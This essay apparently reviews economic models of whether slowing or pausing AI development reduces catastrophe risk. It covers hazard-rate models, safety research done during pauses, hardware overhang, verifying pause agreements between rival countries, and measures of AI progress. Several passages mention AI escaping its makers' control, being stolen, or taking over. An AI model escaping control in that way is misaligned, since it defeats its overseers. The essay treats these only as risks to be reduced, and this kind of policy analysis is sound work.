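Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the same reasoning to AI. In one example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. By the estimate Jones uses, a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1 percent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, so the 10 percent gain is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value life more relative to further consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

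How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches a ceiling.

| γ | Years of using AI before stopping | Consumption at the end, compared with the start | Chance of extinction |
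|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the cost is already 12 percent of consumption, so it is best not to start using AI. Jones says these risks are made up for illustration. The example shows how sharply the answer depends on them, but it isn't a guide to how long to use AI.

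In another version, adopting AI brings a one-time risk of extinction, followed by growth of 10 percent a year for the survivors. With γ at 2, adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent, because people are then trading one risk of death for another.

The model is about how far to go before stopping, and neither version determines the best speed. In the first, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, so using AI half as intensively for twice as long would produce the same growth and the same chance of extinction. Jones notes that the model leaves out safety research, and that it might be best to delay using AI until people can make it less dangerous.

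### The safest speed

The world already contains dangerous technologies, so some risk remains even if progress stops. Let the hazard rate be s + k·v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress, s is this remaining state risk, and k·v^ζ is the transition risk. Dividing by v gives the hazard per unit of progress, s/v + k·v^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 2, this is lowest at the speed where the two kinds of risk are equal. Slowing to that speed lowers the total chance of catastrophe over a given amount of progress, but slowing further raises it.

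The next table assumes that s is 0.1 percent a year, and that full-speed progress adds another 0.9 percent a year and reaches safety after 50 years.

| Speed | Hazard rate per year | Years to reach safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1% | 50 | 39% |
| One third | 0.2% | 150 | 26% |
| One tenth | 0.109% | 500 | 42% |

Here, slowing to a third of full speed reduces the total risk by a third, but slowing to a tenth is worse than not slowing at all. A permanent halt has the lowest hazard rate of any path, at 0.1 percent a year, but never reaches safety.

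In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now emphasise that some growth is safer than none, and criticise earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", because progress brings protective technologies and makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. But that rate could still be lower than the current one, so this conclusion alone doesn't show whether slowing down now would help.

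The answer depends partly on the size of the existing state risk. Natural dangers contribute very little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that they have less than a one in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, so waiting an extra century would add at most about 0.01 percentage points to the risk. Dangers that people have created are probably much larger. A ten-year delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if these dangers amount to 1 percent a century, and about 1 percentage point if they amount to 0.1 percent a year. Even at the higher rate, if safety is the only consideration, someone who thinks that building advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe should accept a ten-year delay that reduces that chance by only 2 percentage points.

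Bostrom reached a similar judgement. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from a reading group on his book, a major reason he considered fast hardware progress undesirable was that the state risks before AI seemed low compared with the transition risk of AI itself. The notes also describe an objection by Kenzi Amodei. No alien civilisations are visible, so something must usually prevent life from spreading through space. This obstacle probably isn't AI that escapes its makers' control, because such an AI might itself spread visibly. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it may therefore be a danger that comes before AI, which would be a reason to hurry. However, the obstacle could equally be in the past, such as the origin of life, and an AI might destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet.

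This comparison assumes that the world waits before it has dangerous AI. If it slows down once such systems exist, the AI may be the main source of state risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models both state risk and transition risk from AI, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Half of the hazard is state risk, and the other half is transition risk with ζ equal to 1. If developers halve their speed throughout but know no more about safety at each level of capability than they would have at full speed, the transition part stays the same and the state part doubles. The chance of catastrophe then rises to 87.5 percent. In this model, slowing can help only through safety research done in the time gained.

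The timing of a slowdown also matters. In the same model, three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the second half of the rise in capability. Without extra safety knowledge, halving the speed only in the first half raises the chance of catastrophe to 79 percent, while halving it only in the second half raises it to 85 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same three-quarters split and divides the hazard into a state part and a transition part, but it describes its numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates from observed AI outcomes.

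### Safety spending that responds to speed

In the cases so far, people take the same precautions at each level of technology, however fast it advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a society that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning a risky process or monitoring for new diseases. If it consumes a share x of what its technology allows, the hazard rate is proportional to x^β, where β (beta) measures how strongly the sacrifice reduces danger. If β is 2, giving up half of possible consumption cuts the hazard rate by three quarters.

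While people are poor, they value extra consumption too highly to give any up for safety, so the hazard rate rises with technology. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they begin to give up a growing share of it, and the hazard rate eventually falls. If γ is above 1, the rate falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

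Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with a hazard rate that is about 0.1 percent a year today and keeps rising for roughly 25 years before the precautions begin. In their simulation, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years, skipping a decade of state risk, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points.

In the same model, a deep enough slowdown can make catastrophe certain even if progress never stops. With the values used in the simulation, survival is possible only if technology in the long run grows faster than the fifth power of time. If it grew with the fourth power, people would keep getting richer and safer, but too slowly to avoid a catastrophe.

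When the danger comes from advancing, the speed exponent at which slowing starts to help also depends on how people respond. Before they start giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the cumulative hazard if ζ is below 1, as in the simple calculation. Once they have started, it does so if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

A brief slowdown lowers the cumulative hazard only if ζ is above a limit that depends on β and γ. In the simulation, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so the limit is 5. If γ were 3, the limit would be 2.

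The limit is higher because people sacrifice more for safety when faster progress makes each moment more dangerous, and relax when progress slows. Suppose that ζ is 2 and people halve the speed for a short stretch. If they kept their precautions the same, the cumulative hazard of that stretch would halve. With the simulation's values for β and γ, they relax their precautions so much that the cumulative hazard rises by about half.

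This result probably overstates the benefit of speed. The model assumes that one sacrifice protects against every danger present at the time. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works this way, however many laboratories are operating. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and running two experiments at once doesn't make that equipment cheaper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the model overemphasises shared protection. They think it likely that in other plausible models, policy would not make acceleration safer.

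### When protection doesn't keep up

The calculations also assume that society chooses its precautions well and that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their conclusion could reverse if either assumption is wrong. In one of their examples, protection improves on a fixed timetable however fast technology advances, and the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time.

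If technology stays at its starting level of 1, the cumulative hazard is 1, which gives a 37 percent chance of survival. If it grows with the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance falls to 14 percent. If it grows faster than 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Slower progress is safer here, and stopping is safest, because technology no longer advances before the coming protection arrives.

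A slowdown confined to AI might resemble this example more than a slowdown of all technology would. Work on medicine, security and regulation could continue while AI capabilities advanced more slowly. But if AI speeds up that work, slowing AI would delay some of the protection too.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk, even judged by how much they usually care about the future. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner think slower progress would lower the cumulative risk only if this policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of growing richer. Their paper also gives no reason to oppose regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

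### Objections and evidence

The 2019 draft drew several objections that still apply to the later versions. The thread on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Shulman's argument that rivalry drives much of the spending on war and dangerous technology. A country that fears conquest, however rich it is, may take risks with everyone's survival. If so, growth need not bring the caution the model predicts. Another reader was willing to accept that countries invest too little in safety, but worried more that competition between them would change the results entirely.

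A reader also pointed out that many of the draft's graphs cover hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100 years. On one graph, faster growth raises the risk over the first century, and the benefit comes later. If the world builds AI that can cause a catastrophe before people become rich enough to pay for safety, that benefit may never come. Another commenter replied that higher growth rates could compress the whole process into decades.

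The same reader thought that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard rate should drop close to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Trammell replied that most of the present hazard probably comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. For illustration, if the current rate were 1 percent a century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent. The case for stopping is stronger if more of the danger comes from new inventions.

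Thorstad objected that the earlier model attributed risks to consumption when they come from technology. This objection is weaker against the 2024 version, in which the hazard rate depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers it. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the earlier model, found some common objections weak but others strong, and advised readers not to change their views much because of the model.

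Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy's *When technology goes bad* reports that drugs and medical devices have risen from about 2 percent of American patents to more than 10 percent. The cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States rose from almost nothing in 1970 to about $1 trillion in 2018. But much of this spending protects people from illness and accidents, so it doesn't show that they would pay as readily to prevent extinction. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out much relevant spending. Clancy also attributes the apparent fall in the danger of nuclear war more to politics than to new safety technology.

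*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the chance that faster science can reduce existential risk at about 50 percent. It still puts the chance that faster science is good for people overall at more than 90 percent, partly because it finds only weak evidence that faster science adds much to extinction risk.

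## What happens in the time that slowing gains

Unlike braking before a wall, slowing AI development may help only by giving people time to make powerful systems safer. The benefit then depends on how well they use that time.

### Less time at every level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive field, partly because a race leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, new AI systems replace old ones twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to study each system and use it in their work. When AI reaches a given level of capability, they know less about safety than they would have at the slower pace.

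A common objection is that slowing AI development would also slow safety research, because that research needs more capable AI. Results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones, and strong systems could do much of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that many precautions are social, and that better AI does little to speed up a parliament's public debate or a treaty negotiation between rival governments. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer who is not in a position to stop when a system fails one.

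Both sides could be partly right, since some safety knowledge comes with time and some with capability. Halving the speed would double what people know at each level of capability if all of that knowledge came with time, but would add nothing if it all came with capability.

### A model of safety knowledge

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan works out what extra time is worth. Gan's model runs from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering to the point when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. During that period, a company moving at full speed uses half its computing power for research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and AI speeds up research as it improves, so capability rises slowly at first and very fast at the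 end.

Safety research builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S, which protects against every later system as well as the present one. The hazard rate is

(h(F) + k(F) × F′) × e^(−S),

where F is the level of capability and F′ is the speed at which it rises. The first term in the brackets is state risk, and the second is transition risk. Slowing alone raises the total of the first and leaves the total of the second unchanged, so it can lower the chance of catastrophe only by increasing S. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk.

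Without any gain in knowledge, halving the speed raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent. But if researchers learn as much each month as they do at full speed, they reach each level of capability with twice the knowledge, and the chance falls to about 43 percent. The same slowdown can therefore help or harm, depending on whether safety knowledge grows with time or with capability.

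### A year's pause, step by step

In the model, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose the company stops raising capability for the first 12 months while continuing its usual safety research, then develops AI exactly as it would have at full speed.

Each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After 12 months, 0.356 of that hazard is left, which reduces it from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause also adds some hazard, because the existing AI remains dangerous while the company waits. But that AI is still fairly weak. Its hazard rate starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows, so the whole year adds only 0.018. The total is 0.511, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

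The 40 percent is an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it. The group judged that full-speed development would take 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. It also judged that outside assessment of each company's risk, with a government cap on that risk, could lower that chance to about 40 percent. Gan treated this policy as a one-year pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce the 40 percent figure. The calculation shows what the group's judgments imply, but nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

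The table repeats the calculation for other productivities, keeping the full-speed chance at 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's figure | Later hazard that remains after the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| A quarter | 77% | 67% |
| Half | 60% | 57% |
| The same | 36% | 40% |
| Double | 13% | 17% |

A year's pause at the start does almost no harm even if researchers learn nothing, but its benefit is very uncertain. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. Gan's figure implies that a year of research removes 64 percent of the later hazard. The two guesses cover different periods, since Gan's year begins when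 AI can already do much of the work, but the choice between them still changes the estimated benefit of a year's delay many times over.

The 75 percent is also higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 to 10 percent, and a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100. With the same productivity, a year's pause would cut a 25 percent chance to about 10 percent.

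### Where the danger lies

The AI at the start of the model is much less dangerous than the AI at the end. At full speed, the hazard rate climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. At that final rate, the chance of catastrophe within a single month would be about 70 percent. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range. The company passes through that half in about the last three months because AI improves so fast near the end.

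Time gained before those last months therefore reduces risk more than time spread evenly. Development that would take 18 months takes 36 if the company works at half speed throughout, or if it pauses for 18 months at the start and then works at the original pace. Researchers have the same amount of knowledge by the end either way, but the chance of catastrophe is 43 percent at half speed and only 27 percent with the pause. The company that pauses does so while AI is still weak, and then spends three months in the most dangerous stretch instead of the six it would spend at half speed.

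Claim C was that slowing a process is worth more than stopping it. This model gives the opposite result for delays of equal length. A temporary stop followed by fast development is better than a steady slowdown, as long as what researchers learn from weak AI protects people from strong AI.

### Learning first, then developing

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both safety and speed. In the main example, the regulator promises that the hazard rate will never exceed 0.0492 a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. A longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state risk alone would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available.

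One policy that can keep both promises is to learn first and then replay the original development path. For 12 months, the company devotes all its compute to safety research. This is 20 times the usual share, but learning is only about 2.7 times as fast because extra compute brings diminishing returns. The company then develops AI at the original full speed, a year late. By then, it has four times as much compute as it would have had at the same stage without the delay, so it needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow the original path. It can devote the rest to safety research.

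This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's main figure. At that productivity, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive no AI services until month 30, so they lose all of the value they would have had in the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as the main figure, a version with smaller losses for customers would be enough. The company would learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers afterwards, which would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent and still leave about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

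The monthly cap by itself gives much weaker protection. Thirty months at a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk under the learning policy is far lower because the hazard rate stays well below the cap most of the time.

### When safety research is unproductive

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the main figure, no policy can keep both of the regulator's promises. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, it is unknown whether any policy can. A regulator could keep the cap and miss the deadline, but the delay would grow quickly as productivity falls. One way to keep the cap is to slow development just enough to stay under it, which delays AI by a year at the main figure, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

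When safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown can increase the risk. In one of Gan's examples, a rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, so development takes 30 months instead of 18. With no gain in knowledge, the extra exposure raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule, which requires researchers to work with AI models that are 21 months old, raises the chance by 16.8 points because most of the delay comes near the end, when the AI in use is most dangerous.

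Early research also loses its advantage if its lessons don't carry over to stronger systems. In a version of the model with only state risk, half of the knowledge becomes useless as capability rises from its starting level to its final one. Learning first then achieves both promised results only if research is more productive than in the main figure. A regulator therefore needs evidence on how much hazard a month of safety research removes and how long its results stay useful, and nobody has answered either question.

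### Learning by doing and by waiting

Over time, safety research can make a technology less dangerous, and people can also learn how dangerous it already was. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of learning this. People learn by doing when they develop or use more of the technology and see what happens. They learn by waiting when evidence arrives over time while the scale stays the same, as when a drug's side effects appear only after several years. Learning by doing is risky because a harmful technology may be impossible to withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

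Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a technology is safe and brings a benefit of 10 a year, and a 20 percent chance that it does irreversible damage of 30 a year. Introducing it now brings an expected benefit of 2 a year, or 20 over ten years. If waiting a year would show whether it is safe, people could reject it if it was harmful, and the expected benefit would be 8 a year for nine years, or 72. If the damage would show only once the technology was in use, waiting would just lose a year of expected benefit.

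A regulator may know less than the company building the technology, and the company may care less than the regulator about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level of technology at each date, works best when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. The company pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. As new evidence comes in, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it unchanged.

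Their first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better guarantee in the worst case. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. If the company does know more, it may stay below the cap, but only because it has bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes. Society fears the harm at least as much as the company does, so it also benefits from this caution.

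The second theorem proves that, if the number of technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. For example, a rule that rewarded companies for moving up to the cap might offer the same initial guarantee, but the regulator would later do better by removing the reward, because a company with bad news would then be more willing to stop.

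These proofs rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the technology is either good, so that more is always better, or bad, so that more is always worse, and that nobody can reverse it. The company must know at least as much as the regulator and differ from society only in giving more weight to gains relative to losses. The regulator must be able to see how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap. AI might not fit these assumptions, because it could bring large benefits and large harms together, and a company might hide how capable its newest system is.

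The theorems support adjusting the cap to the evidence instead of fixing it in advance. They don't determine how fast AI should advance, or show that slowing is better than stopping. The cap can stay level for years, which amounts to a pause, and with bad enough evidence it need never rise again. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the results still hold if people can make a bad technology good over time, as long as this is no easier at a larger scale. In that case, waiting gives people time both to discover harm and to prevent it.

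### Early or late

If people can delay for only a limited time, they have to decide when to do it. In Gan's model, the value of one more month of waiting is mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard rate during the wait. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later, less hazard lies ahead and the AI in use is more dangerous, so a month of waiting is worth less. After month 15.9 of full-speed development, waiting adds more risk than it removes if people learn at the usual rate.

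A 12-month pause at the very start does best if the company moves its capability researchers' compute to safety research, leaving a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. However, stronger AI might make safety research more productive, and early lessons might become outdated. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best time moves to month 9.2, but pausing then instead of at the start only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27 percent.

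In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a stronger case for a late pause. Until AGI exists, safety researchers must work with weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions, change it and use it in their research. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers use up the most promising ideas. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

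The recommended speed also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today. He assumes that an average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and could have about 1,400 if superintelligence ends ageing. On those numbers, launching it immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. Delay does a lot of harm in this calculation because about 170,000 people die every day while they wait.

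This also means the best delay is longest when safety research is moderately slow. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths.

The calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little from a delay of a few years. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he originally planned to ask which timing would minimise existential risk but set that question aside, and that other important factors would also affect the best date. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances (haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*). But the case for pausing once AGI exists depends on safety research becoming much faster when researchers have the real system, not on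 counting only present people.

Gan's late pause is dangerous because a powerful AI remains in use while researchers study it. At the end of full-speed development, state risk alone is about 0.6 a month. In Bostrom's basic model, the finished system does no harm until someone deploys it, so the only danger during the pause is the ordinary risk of death. A late pause looks much better if people can safely contain a powerful system while they study it, but they need to learn more before building one that might escape or be stolen. Bostrom warns that systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and this danger shortens the best pause in his model.

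The two papers also measure from different starting points. Gan's "early" pause begins when AI can already automate software engineering, which may be late in the period that Bostrom wants to pass through quickly. Someone could consistently favour moving fast until then and pausing afterwards. Bostrom adds a political reason not to pause too early. People might decide that the pause had been pointless and refuse another when it would do more good.

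Setting a fixed launch date may be worse than deciding when to launch based on test results. In another version of Bostrom's model, researchers repeatedly test the finished system, and its chance of failing each test equals its current chance of causing a catastrophe. The results usually distinguish a 90 percent risk from a 10 percent one, but they can't reliably distinguish 10 percent from 20 percent. Even so, launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones improves the expected outcome. This works only if decision-makers are willing to wait when the results are bad.

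### Hardware that piles up

Companies might keep buying computer chips during a pause and then use them all when it ends. Researchers call this stock of unused computing power a hardware overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, because AI might then advance explosively and leave people no chance to get used to weaker systems first. Some people have argued for developing AI as fast as possible to prevent an overhang.

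Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AI could leap ahead even if the most advanced system needed a large share of the world's computers. It might invent more efficient algorithms and chips, and soon thousands of fast systems could run where one ran before. They see plenty of room for greater efficiency, because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human body about as much as a large light bulb. Alternatively, training a system might need more computers than running it, so the end of training would free enough hardware to run many copies, without any pause.

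They also argue that building AI earlier doesn't teach people how to control it, because some of the work has to be done in sequence, no matter how many systems are available. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to defend fast development, and later rushed to build far more computing hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that the argument was an excuse. The buildout shows that racing doesn't necessarily keep hardware from growing, but Altman's motives don't affect whether the overhang is real.

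Their reply weakens the case for racing more than it answers the worry about pausing, because a pause could still make later progress faster. In Gan's model, a company that pauses for the first 12 months and then returns half of its compute to capability research finishes only 5.2 months late. It completes the remaining development in about 11 months instead of 18 because it has four times as much compute as it would have had at the start.

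That catch-up can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, the year of waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster, which removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. But a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the AI in use during the wait is already too dangerous.

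This result holds only if transition risk rises no more than in proportion to speed. After the pause, the company goes through the last levels about 35 percent faster than it would have without one. With a speed exponent of 1, this lowers the hazard from each of those levels by about 13 percent because the company spends less time there, but with an exponent of 2, it raises the hazard by about 5 percent. Overhang is therefore most worrying when rapid progress is itself a large part of the danger, which is also when slowing down has the most direct benefit.

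The rules after a pause matter as much as the hardware. Progress can jump if companies may use all their new compute to catch up. If they must return to the original pace, as in Gan's learning policy, the extra compute can go to safety research instead, which allows more learning without further delay.

### Why a longer pause is harder to verify

Spare compute also makes it easier to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries that agree to stop raising AI capability when one is six months ahead. The other would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader, which gets slower as the gap closes. During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding compute. After a year, a secret programme could close the same gap in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months.

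Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover cheating before the cheating country takes the lead. Gan works out how much monitoring would deter cheating and whether both countries would be willing to pay for it. In Gan's example, inspections at the start must be good enough to find a secret programme after an average of 31 months. This gives a 32 percent chance of discovery within the first 12 months, which is enough to make cheating unattractive. By month 24, the average has to be about 15 months. The countries would stop paying for enough monitoring after month 18.9, but if monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8.

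How the countries use the spare time affects how long the agreement lasts. If both also promise to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors can check this, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable to each. In the example, the agreement would then last until month 25.5. An agreement is harder to sustain between more equal rivals. A country six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement would fail from the start unless monitoring were cheaper.

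Gan chose the values each country places on winning, survival and cooperation for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. In the main scenario, the leader would still finish first if it restarted on schedule after a 36-month pause, even though the other country had secretly overtaken it along the way. The result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last workable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the time needed to catch up would stay at 12 months, but companies would no longer gain the extra compute that lets them learn first with so little sacrifice.

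## What corresponds to speed and impact in AI development

Gan's model assumes a full speed and a level of danger. Applying the car analogy to real AI systems requires a way to measure how fast the systems are improving and an account of the harm caused by that speed. The table matches each part of the analogy to a part of AI development.

| Car | AI development | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
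| Speed | How much AI capability grows in a year | People can measure it, but the measures disagree |
| Distance to the wall | How much more capable AI can become before it does great harm | Nobody knows this distance |
| Energy of the impact | Harm | Well for harms that come in degrees, badly for a single irreversible one |
| Reaction and braking | Noticing a danger, agreeing to hold back and doing it | Well, although agreement may take years |
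| Coasting | Progress without further effort | Badly, because research stops when the spending does |
| One driver | Many companies and governments | Badly |

### How fast AI is advancing

The research group Epoch AI combines AI models' scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Since then the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Halving today's speed to about 7 points a year would therefore leave AI improving slightly faster than in 2023.

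Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Epoch's trend line stood at 168 that week and would not reach 174 until April 2027, so the two models arrived about five months early. But by Epoch's method, the next record-holder had a 90 percent chance of scoring between 164.5 and 174.1. Because 174 is just inside that range, it suggests a faster pace but doesn't establish one.

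Pretraining loss gives a different picture. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models and proposed it as a measure that companies could share. Pachocki expresses it as log-perplexity, the logarithm of a model's perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose between four equally likely ones.

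OpenAI's record covers 13 models tested on code from the company's own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year before the change and is now falling by about 14 percent a year.

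When AI appears to have sped up depends on whether progress is measured by Epoch's index or by loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Epoch's index rose from 126 to 153 between the same two models. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to reasoning and to training after pretraining. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

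Measuring speed by loss alone could therefore mislead a regulator. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. A company that had reached such a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, and its AI would keep improving while its measured speed was zero.

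The sevenfold acceleration may also be partly temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the jump reflects delayed progress arriving together, a longer average is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying speed. On Cotra and Denain's fitted lines, loss fell by an average of about 0.056 a year over the three years to November 2026, which is about two and a half times the old rate. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

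AI progress may accelerate on some tasks but not on others. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### Why an index point is not a unit of harm

A car's speed and mass determine its energy, but no formula converts index points into harm. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. If Epoch had assigned 170 to GPT-5, the same progress in AI would now equal 28 points a year.

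Equal steps on such a scale also have unequal effects. Suppose each step in ability multiplies an AI's odds of completing a task by 2.7. An AI that succeeds half the time would succeed 73 percent of the time after one step and 88 percent after two. An AI that starts at 1 percent would reach only about 3 percent after one step and 7 percent after two. If the task is harmful, such as breaking into a bank, the danger follows an S-shaped curve like the one for pedestrian deaths.

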